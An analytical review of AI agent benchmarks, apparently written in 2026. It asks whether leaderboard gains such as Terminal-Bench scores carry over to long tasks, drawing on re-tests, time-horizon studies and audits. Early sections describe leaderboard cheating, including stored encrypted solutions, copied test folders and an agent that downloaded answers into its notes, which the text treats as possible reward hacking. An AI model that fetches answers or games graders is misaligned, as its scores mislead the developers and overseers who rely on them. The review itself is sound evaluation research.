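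The second incident was much more serious. The maintainers found that OB-1 contained encrypted solutions to the tasks and removed it from the leaderboard, and the company apologized publicly. Monk Z (2026), in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, counted recorded solutions for 48 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Monk Z develops a competing agent and had a reason to look for faults, but the maintainers' finding and the apology support the accusation. The encryption also makes it hard to believe that the solutions were included by accident.

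It is less clear whether QuantFlow, the company behind an agent called Pilot, meant to game the test. Pilot's set-up copied each task's test folder into the place where the agent worked. QuantFlow said this was left over from adapting its internal testing code. The maintainers removed the entry but invited the company to submit again.

The fourth case is ForgeCode, an open-source coding agent, and accounts of it differ. The agent begins each task by writing a file of notes for itself. The benchmark's maintainers found several attempts in which it had downloaded the solution and put it in the notes. They changed those scores to zero but did not remove the entry. By this account, a model was reward hacking inside a harness that made it easy.

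Stein and Brown's group at the University of Pennsylvania instead accused the developers of cheating. They examined 364 transcripts from the submission, and on two tasks the notes clearly contained the exact answer the grader required. In one, the notes included an explanation that an earlier run had failed, along with the answer it should have written. This looks more like feedback from a previous attempt than an ordinary web page, although transcripts of earlier attempts can also end up on the web. The group could see only the parts of the notes that appear in the transcripts, so they could not determine who or what had put the answers there.

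They also estimated how much the notes raised ForgeCode's score by replacing the result of every attempt that mentioned the notes with that of the next-best submission using the same model. ForgeCode's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and because the top scores on the leaderboard were close together, its rank fell from first to 14th. This probably overstates the effect of cheating, because notes can help an agent without containing any answers.

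*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, a wider audit by the same group, reported problems with at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks. These cases differ widely, and many could have happened without a dishonest developer, since a model with web access can break the rules without its developer knowing.

### What the gaming earned

A harness that supplies answers is a clear example of a method that raises a score and does nothing else. If the field selects for scores, such a harness should do well, and OB-1 did for a short time. According to Monk Z, the entry with the stored solutions appeared on 7 March 2026 and was in first place on 13 March. By 30 March ForgeCode was at the top, so OB-1 led the board for about three weeks at most.

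First place was probably worth something to OpenBlock Labs. Its letter to investors about an earlier entry, *Terminal Bench Leaderboard as of August 2025* (2025), said that coming second had created "immediate go-to-market leverage". The company hoped for partnerships with Apple, Microsoft and others, and named first place as its next goal. The letter shows why a company might be tempted to cheat, but not whether the later entry brought in any customers or money before its removal.

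The method could not spread either, because the answers were useful only while OpenBlock Labs kept them hidden, and copying the method would not have helped anyone build a better agent. It still harmed research, because for a while developers of honest agents compared their results with a score that no honest agent had earned. Some may have changed their plans as a result.

ForgeCode's case is more relevant to the charge against the field, because other people did draw lessons from its score. ForgeCode announced its 81.8% on 16 March, in the second part of *Benchmarks Don't Matter* (2026), and was still first two weeks later. The software company Tensorlake then published *ForgeCode* (2026), which credited the result to details of the harness, such as the format in which it describes tools to the model and its ability to run several tools at once. If some of the points came from answers in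 the notes, readers could easily have overestimated these features.

Most of ForgeCode's rise may still have been legitimate. The first part, ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter*, describes the agent's rise from about 25% to 78.4%, ten points above Google's reported score for the same model. Some of the changes sound useful for any task. For example, renaming the file-editing tool's inputs to words that models often see in training reduced errors, and forcing the agent to keep a to-do list helped raise the score from 38% to 66%.

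ForgeCode made other changes specifically to suit Terminal-Bench. In ordinary use, its agent asked the user questions when a request was unclear, which ForgeCode calls exactly the right behaviour. Terminal-Bench has no user to answer, so the company built a separate mode in which the agent never asks. It also made the agent think hard for its first ten messages and less afterwards, a number it chose by studying Terminal-Bench's tasks. None of this breaks any rule, so an audit for cheating would not object to it. But an agent that never asks questions and thinks hard only at the start could do badly on a month-long project with a vague brief. ForgeCode says its changes worked with several different models, but that does not show they would work on different tasks.

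## Do published methods keep their gains when re-tested?

Re-tests give better evidence than ForgeCode's results, which it measured on the leaderboard it was trying to win. In a re-test, other researchers run a published method alongside older or simpler methods that they have set up with equal care, and see how much of the gain remains. Comparing whole models cannot isolate the effect of one method, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

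A published gain may disappear when somebody repeats the original comparison fairly, which means it was never real. Or it may be real but limited to the kind of short task on which the researchers measured it. The criticism of benchmarks is mainly about these limited gains. A gain that was never real comes from a careless experiment, which researchers could have avoided without running any long tasks.

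### Recommender systems and image search

Recommender systems choose which films, books or products to show each user. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this task. They asked the authors for any missing code and data and waited 30 days, but could reproduce only seven of the papers.

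They ran these seven networks with the original code and settings. They also ran several much simpler methods. One recommends whatever users with similar tastes liked, and another recommends the same popular items to everyone. An automatic search tried 35 settings for each simple method that had any to tune.

The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh clearly beat them, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. On data from the review site Epinions, five suggestions per user from one of the six, a 2018 network, included the right item 42% of the time. Suggesting the five most popular items to everyone did so 54% of the time, but the original paper did not include this comparison. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple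 methods could beat 11 of 12 networks.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues attribute much of the problem to weak baselines. Researchers often compared a new network only with earlier networks, which had themselves beaten only badly tuned methods. Papers also used different datasets and measures, so readers could not compare their results directly, as they could in the Netflix Prize. The follow-up found that none of the complex networks consistently beat older techniques such as matrix factorisation. The field's problem seems to have been too little benchmark competition rather than too much.

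Metric learning researchers shared their datasets but still overstated their progress. Metric learning trains a neural network to place similar images close together, so that a program can, for example, find other photographs of the same species of bird. Many new methods change the loss, which is the formula that training tries to minimise. Papers often claimed more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim tested 13 losses from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and image processing. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of automatic search, without using the test images, and trained the network with it ten times.

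The results were almost flat when plotted by year. On a set of bird photographs, the 2006 loss scored 68.1%, slightly higher than any newer loss. The best newer loss beat it by 3.7 points on photographs of cars and by 3.1 points on photographs of products sold online. The field had made some progress, but scores had not come close to doubling.

The old methods had looked so bad partly because many papers copied their scores instead of running the methods. Some of the scores apparently came from a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Another widely cited paper used a stronger network than competing papers did. Musgrave and colleagues also found that most researchers checked accuracy on the test images during training and reported the best figure. The shared test did contribute to this problem, because researchers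 were fitting their methods to it.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In 2025 many papers proposed new ways to improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. A common test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, so each right answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested some of the resulting models. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's random choices. Each model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, so a five-point gain in a single run is very weak evidence of improvement.

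They then ran each published model ten times on the AIME and three times on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the average scores, in per cent, for a few of these models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
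| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but when re-tested, Open-RS1 did no better than its starting model. DeepScaleR's gain was real, and it was as large on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one. LIMR and Oat-Zero had real gains, but only on certain tests. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 exam and 12 on MATH-500, but none on the 2025 exam, which took place after LIMR's starting model was released. The 2025 exam was also harder for this model, so a smaller gain would not have been surprising.

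Training a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions held up better. The gains usually appeared on every test, including the 2025 exam. But OpenThinker2, which was trained this way, did much better than its predecessor on both AIME exams and worse on a set of olympiad problems (46.9%, down from 55.6%). Hochlehnert and colleagues note that its losses came on tests missing from the developers' announcement, and suspect that the developers chose training data to suit the tests they reported.

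Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven popular papers reported for their starting models with official or standardised results, and found that most of the papers' scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly tested starting model. Prabhu also worked on the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which supplied some of the reference scores, so the two studies are not fully independent.

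A model can gain points by learning to write its answer in the format the grader reads. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect in models trained on mathematics and then given general multiple-choice tests, where a gain would suggest that their learning carries over to other subjects. When asked for an average speed, one model ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before the training and put the letter B in a formatted box afterward. Both answers were correct, but a grader that reads only the box marked the first one wrong.

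Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points with graders copied from public code. It was 4.0 points when a grader that accepted either answer format scored the same answers, so 82% of the apparent gain came from formatting. Formatting accounted for almost none of the gain in a larger pair that other researchers had trained differently. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some graders to tests their makers had not used them for, so the gains in published papers may be less inflated. The remaining 4.0 points appear to be a real gain outside mathematics.

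### Rewards at random

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to distrust gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training the model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, according to the later conference version of the paper, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, according to the first version.

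The training algorithm, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It also limits how far each update can change the model. Shao and colleagues show that this limit favours habits the model already has, even when rewards are random and should roughly cancel out. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote its solutions as computer code without running the code, and its answers were right more often when it did. Under spurious rewards, the share of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, from other developers, often gained nothing from the same training.

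In 2025, a researcher with a new but useless training method could therefore have tested it only on Qwen2.5-Math and published a large gain in good faith. The later version recommends testing every method on several model families, with random rewards as a control.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation: Qwen had memorised the test. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. It completed a fifth of the 2024 AIME problems this way but none from 2025, which may be why LIMR improved scores on the 2024 exam but not the 2025 one. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards produced steady gains on these.

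That experiment changed two things at once, because long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of problem from competition questions. Writing code might help with only one kind. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists a third possibility, that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains, which depend on how strong the model already is. The review describes the question as open.

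The gain from spurious rewards depends heavily on the model, whatever its cause. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped Llama on only two of the logic tasks tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two saved stages of OLMo 2's training had different outcomes even when given the same answers with the same random rewards. A re-test on one model may therefore not show whether a method works on another, even if the method fails the re-test.

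### Agents against simpler agents

The tests described so far all use single questions. Agents' work is closer to long tasks, and researchers have proposed many designs that make an agent plan, reflect on its mistakes or divide the work among several copies of a model. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested three such designs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. LDB debugs its code step by step, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write down why its last attempt failed before it tries again.

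Kapoor and colleagues compared these with three very simple agents:

- "Retry" runs the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests that come with the problem.
- "Warming" does the same but makes the model's choices a little more random each time.
- "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

The best of the elaborate designs was not significantly more accurate than warming. LDB and Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had proposed an agent design and compared it with any of the three simple agents on HumanEval.

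Repeated attempts can raise a score substantially. The score of the coding system AlphaCode rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, and to over 30% with a million. A design that makes many calls to the model may therefore score higher because of the number of calls rather than because of planning or reflection.

But retrying works on HumanEval because every problem comes with tests that the agent can use to decide whether to try again. Someone redesigning a large program seldom has such tests, so the simple agents would lose their advantage too. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection and debugging may help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench. There is some reason to doubt this, because the survey by Chen and colleagues cites work in which models did not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside feedback.

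Many of the same researchers later built a leaderboard that runs agents under common conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. In 21 of 36 comparisons, letting a model reason for longer left its accuracy the same or lower. The abstract slightly overstates this as "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", because the 21 include ties. The models were also from 2025, and in Cursor's 2026 tests, extra effort still helped Opus 4.8 a little when it had no access to the answers.

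On the leaderboard, specialised harnesses also usually beat a general-purpose one on their own benchmarks. CORE-Agent has instructions written for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. It beat the general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on that benchmark. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a specialised harness won 11 of 12. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues did not test either specialised harness on other work, so the gains may be confined to these benchmarks.

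One apparent gain was not real. The customer service benchmark τ-bench comes with an agent that is given worked examples before it starts, and some of those examples came from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only when they searched the transcripts, after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded the results.

### Planning on harder questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is one of the few re-tests of planning with hypotheses published in advance. GAIA contains questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace tested five models with three harnesses, using 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. In ReAct, the standard harness, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, it writes a full plan before using any tools. The third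 divides the work among a planner, an actor that carries out the steps, and a rater that reviews progress.

The choice of harness mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where the best and worst harnesses were 28 points apart, compared with 3 points on the easier questions. These figures exclude runs affected by a software defect. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points on the harder questions and 13 on the easier ones, so the large contrast between the two levels appears only when the affected runs are excluded.

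If the contrast is real, it supports Lotfi and colleagues' worry that benchmarks cause the field to lose useful ideas. A researcher who tested the two planning designs only on easy questions would have concluded that they hardly mattered and might have dropped them.

But the tools may explain part of the 28 points, because the two planning harnesses used a web search tool while ReAct kept the browser from the standard version of the test. Dividing the work among three roles beat ReAct on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. For Gemini, writing the plan first was the cheapest and most accurate design on those questions. Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness was wrong for Opus.

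### The same model in a different harness

A harness can also score higher because it is faster. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found gaps of up to 29.9 points between OpenAI's Codex and the simpler Terminus-2 when both used the same model. Codex's lead came from its speed, which is a real advantage for users in a hurry, and not from solving problems that Terminus-2 could not solve.

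In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found smaller differences on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses, and each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across the harnesses. All but the largest of these differences could have been due to chance. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used per solved task varied far more, by up to 40 times.

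METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) comes closest to a direct answer for long tasks. It compared the time horizons models reached in the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with those they reached in METR's own general-purpose harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, which has the model propose several possible actions and rate them before taking one. Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

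Neither commercial harness, Claude Code or Codex, had a significant advantage. METR resampled the results many times to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, its time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest some reasons for METR's result. Claude Code prompts the model to keep to-do lists for long tasks, and in one run Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, concluded at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of starting again. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. The companies built both harnesses mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, so the harnesses may still be useful to those people.

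Together, the experiments of METR and of Buchanan and colleagues give the best available example of a gain that does not carry over. Codex scored far higher than a simple harness on a benchmark with tight time limits, but it did no better than a general-purpose harness on a measure of how long a task the agent could complete. The example is imperfect because the two teams used different models and compared Codex with different harnesses. METR also warns that its adapted versions of the commercial harnesses were still rough, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might use it better than GPT-5 did.

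### The ideal experiment

To test whether a method helps on long tasks, a researcher would build two agents that differ only in that method. For example, only one might keep notes between steps. Both would get equal tuning and the same limits on tokens and time. They would attempt short and long tasks from the same line of work, none of which could have been in the models' training data. The researcher would then repeat the experiment with models from several companies.

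The comparison would measure the method's gain on short tasks and on long ones. If both gains vanished under equal budgets, the published gain either was never real or came only from using a larger budget. If the gain held on short tasks but not on long ones, the method would be an example of what critics describe, a higher benchmark score that does not help on long tasks.

| Re-test | What it compared | Models | Budgets | Task length |
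|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues on HumanEval | Elaborate designs and simple retrying | A few, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Different, with costs reported | Short |
| Kapoor and colleagues on nine benchmarks | Specialised and general harnesses | 9 | Different, with costs reported | Mixed, not compared by length |
| Starace | Two planning designs and ReAct | 5 | Different, with costs reported | Two levels of difficulty |
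| Vats and Golev | Three open-source harnesses | 2 | Different, with tokens reported | Not compared by length |
| METR | Commercial and general harnesses | 2 | Same token limit for each model | Short and long |

METR came closest to the ideal design, but it compared whole harnesses, each combining many methods, and used a different pair for each model. Starace better isolated the effect of planning but included no very long tasks.

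One obstacle to re-testing is the expense of running agents enough times. If two agents each solve about half of their tasks, a researcher needs about 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d² runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between their success rates. For a difference of 10 percentage points (d = 0.1), that is 400 runs of each agent. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gain on short tasks and the gain on long ones takes about 800 runs of each agent at each length, or 3,200 in all. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat.

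Half of those runs would be long. If each used 8 million tokens (METR's limit for Opus 4.5) at $15 per million (Anthropic's 2025 price for Opus 4.1 input tokens), the long runs alone would cost about $192,000 before discounts. That would test one method on one model. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their whole leaderboard.

New methods also appear faster than anyone could re-test them at that price. Chen and colleagues sorted the papers in their survey into six categories, and in most of them, 58% to 77% of the papers were from 2026. They say it is an open problem how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

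An easier first step would be to repeat METR's test on harnesses that their builders tuned to a leaderboard. Running ForgeCode and ReAct on METR's tasks, with the same model and token budget, would show how much ForgeCode's gain on Terminal-Bench helps an agent finish longer tasks.

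## Do higher scores bring success on long tasks?

Models that score higher on short tasks have mostly done better on longer ones too, when a program can grade both. There is less evidence about work that people have to judge, and it is less encouraging. All the evidence comes from comparing whole models, not single methods.

The criticism of benchmarks depends on whether agents get better at long tasks as their scores rise. A low success rate on long tasks does not settle this by itself. Suppose agents complete half of all tidy, automatically graded tasks that take a person eight hours, but reach the same success rate on messy work only when it takes one hour. If both lengths double every four months, messy work is three doublings, or one year, behind. The criticism would look much stronger if the tidy figure rose from eight hours to 64 while the messy one stayed at one.

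### Time horizons

The best evidence that they do comes from METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

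The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The paper also reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another problem. Critics say the field neglects this kind of work. However developers raised scores over these 20 months, the models improved at more than fifteen-minute repairs, so the growth is strong evidence against the broadest version of the critics' charge.

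A 27-hour horizon still represents much less than 27 hours of an employee's work. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would, and someone who knew the code would finish sooner. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole solution than when a program checked it.

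But agents sometimes do better than a naive reading of their horizons would predict. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes agents that did so on very long software projects, working alone, though imperfectly. Cotra guessed that the horizon on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The 27-hour figure is well below that, though it comes from a harder set of tasks.

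### Does a gain at one length appear at the others?

A time horizon can rise even if a model gets no better at the longest tasks, because METR fits its curve to results from tasks of every length. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7 completes 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If training on short tasks raises its success rate on fifteen-minute tasks to 89% but leaves its rate on four-hour tasks at 20%, the fitted horizon still rises to 79 minutes. If the improvement were general, the same gain on fifteen-minute tasks would come with a rise to 33% on four-hour tasks, and the horizon would reach 120 minutes.

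The two cases differ in β, because a model that had improved only on short tasks would have a steeper curve than other models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's original method gives each model its own β, while a later version uses the same β for all of them. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well each version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, and the version with a single β did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

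They needed this result only to choose a starting point for their own statistical models, but it is some of the best evidence on whether higher scores carry over to long tasks. If some developers had trained models that were good at short tasks and no better at long ones, giving each model its own β should have improved the predictions. The test would probably miss small differences, because a method with fewer numbers to estimate can predict better even when it is slightly wrong. The test also covers only tasks that a program can grade.

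Nguyen and Fithian's main finding is that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, whatever their length. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many SWE-bench repairs fall in the two-to-30-minute range. *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues more generally that the time a task takes humans probably cannot explain its difficulty by itself, and proposes also tracking other features, such as the combined cost of the human and AI work the task takes.

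The flat range casts little doubt on recent progress, since leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago and longer tasks are harder for them beyond that length. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the pattern could change again above about 30 hours, the longest that METR's tasks covered. They also assume that the tasks represent real work.

Time horizons can be compared directly with SWE-bench Verified results for four models. METR's study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches reports how many of 95 tasks from that benchmark each model passed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the same models' horizons on METR's original set of tasks.

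| Model | SWE-bench tasks passed, of 95 | Time horizon in minutes (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 56 (28–94) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 86 (44–144) |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 138 (68–281) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 122 (59–252) |

The two orders agree except that the last two models are swapped, which gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.8. A random order of four models would give a coefficient at least that high one time in six. The models are also in order of release, so anything that improved during 2025 would show a similar correlation with the SWE-bench score.

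GPT-5 passed only one more SWE-bench task than Opus 4, but its time horizon was 60% longer. The confidence intervals are wide enough that much of the difference in horizon could be chance. If the difference is real, it fits the argument that a tiny gain per step compounds into a large one over many steps.

### How firm the numbers are

The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although that time is often estimated from a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so the true value of a 27-hour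 horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the trend. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. This would change the trend, because their quick times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are.

The measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks. The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. It later warned that horizons above 16 hours measured with that set were unreliable.

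The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark makers, it mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two.

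A developer could also train for this test. METR had published short descriptions of many of its tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that a model could lengthen its horizon by practising on the same topics. Its author thought that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had faced only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so training on such contests could help a lot. The larger task set makes this harder. METR also searches its transcripts for reward hacking, has several people review the suspicious runs, and corrects their scores. But these checks are meant to catch cheating, not a model that solves the tasks because it practised on similar contests.

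Outside software, horizons can be far shorter. METR reported in a January note that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR nevertheless found similar exponential growth in other fields. If the horizon for computer use also doubled every 3.6 months, it would trail software's by 19 to 24 months.

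A time horizon makes little sense for some kinds of work, because longer tasks are not clearly harder for AI models. The note cites SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and success. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar problems with video understanding and a broad range of office tasks. A company therefore cannot use METR's trend to judge how quickly agents are improving at such work.

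### Hours at a terminal

Other researchers have built long tasks of their own and got much lower success rates. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, published 46 tasks in July 2026 that an agent carries out by typing commands. In one, it rewrites three Python libraries from bare outlines and without any tests. In another, it acts as a lawyer on four matters involving about 600 documents. The grader splits each task into K parts, gives part k a score r_k between 0 and 1 and a weight w_k, and computes the reward

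R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k.

A task counts as solved if R is at least 0.95.

The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28.3%. The average across models was 6.4%. Runs lasted 88.9 minutes on average, with a limit of 90, and cost about $3.60 to $26 each, depending on the model. Only 50 runs solved the task, while 90 came close, with a reward between 0.75 and 0.95.

These figures are far below the scores of around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks were designed to be difficult. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and adjusted the tasks until they were hard for it. A benchmark made this way will start with low scores even if models are improving quickly on long tasks.

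Problems with the benchmark also caused some of the failures. In October, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repaired defects in the tasks and the software that ran them, doubled the time limit to three hours and added 31 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 7 of the 46 original tasks in July. After these changes, it solved 14 of 47 tasks, the original 46 and a similar new one.

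The extra time probably explains less than half of this improvement, because Sol's average reward on the 47 tasks in October was already 0.53 after one hour and rose only to 0.58 by the end. The repairs must have helped, and the high reasoning effort that Li and colleagues used for every model in October may have helped too.

The new version also shows a gain that did not carry over from one kind of long task to another. In thirty of the added tasks, the agent sees what a hidden scientific or engineering program produced in six situations and has to write a program that matches it in three others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than Sol, was much better at these reconstruction tasks but no better at the rest.

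| Tasks solved | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (30 tasks) | 18 | 24 |
| Other work (47 tasks) | 14 | 13 |
| All 77 tasks | 32 | 37 |

Astra solved 37 tasks (48.1%), the most of the 15 models tested. If its advantage over Sol on reconstruction tasks had held on the other tasks, it would have solved about nine more of them than Sol. Li and colleagues report one run per task, so chance could hide a small improvement, but probably not one that large.

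Both groups contain long tasks with automatic grading, so neither length nor the grader explains the difference. One possible reason is that a reconstruction comes with six correct outputs, which the agent can compare with its own at any time. In many of the other tasks, the agent must find what is wrong with a broken analysis and has much less to compare against. Twelve of the 24 tasks that no model solved were repairs of this kind. Agents did best on software and systems tasks and worst on scientific computing and imaging.

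The benchmark also gives agents help that they might not get at work. Whenever an agent declares a task finished, the harness runs the grader and sends the agent back to work if the task is incomplete. Astra typically first declared a task finished after seven minutes. Across all models, 92% of these declarations came in runs that never passed. Fewer runs would have succeeded if the first declaration had ended the run, as it might when an employee leaves an agent unattended.

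Open-weight models did improve over time, as those released in July and August beat those from April and June. Across all 15 models, 192 of 1,145 runs succeeded (16.8%). That is higher than the 6.4% success rate in July, but the increase does not measure progress because the models, tasks and time limit had all changed.

The tests have also become expensive. The average cost per task in October was $48.41. Astra's average was $397.16, or about $30,600 for one pass through all 77 tasks. Because agents reread a growing history at every step, the third hour took about half of the money, but it produced only a fifth of the solutions. Li and colleagues used list prices and ignored the discounts that companies offer on repeated text, so the real costs were probably lower. Even so, few university groups could afford to test every new idea this way.

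### What maintainers would merge

Short tasks can also be hard to grade, and METR's merge study measured how much that matters. The tasks were small repairs, so length had little to do with the result. The four maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models from 2024 and 2025. Most of these patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, without being told which patches were human.

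The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that human work would score 100%. On this scale, the models' rates were on average 24 points lower than their scores from the automatic grader. Without the adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI patches that had passed the tests was below 40%.

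The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score. That difference would support the charge if confirmed, but METR calls it weak evidence. Its standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score.

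If accepted patches rose more slowly than benchmark scores, that would be weak evidence that higher scores don't help. If maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass, a ten-point gain on the benchmark brings a five-point gain in accepted patches. A company that used the benchmark as a forecast would overestimate how many patches would be accepted, but it would still be right to choose the model with the higher score.

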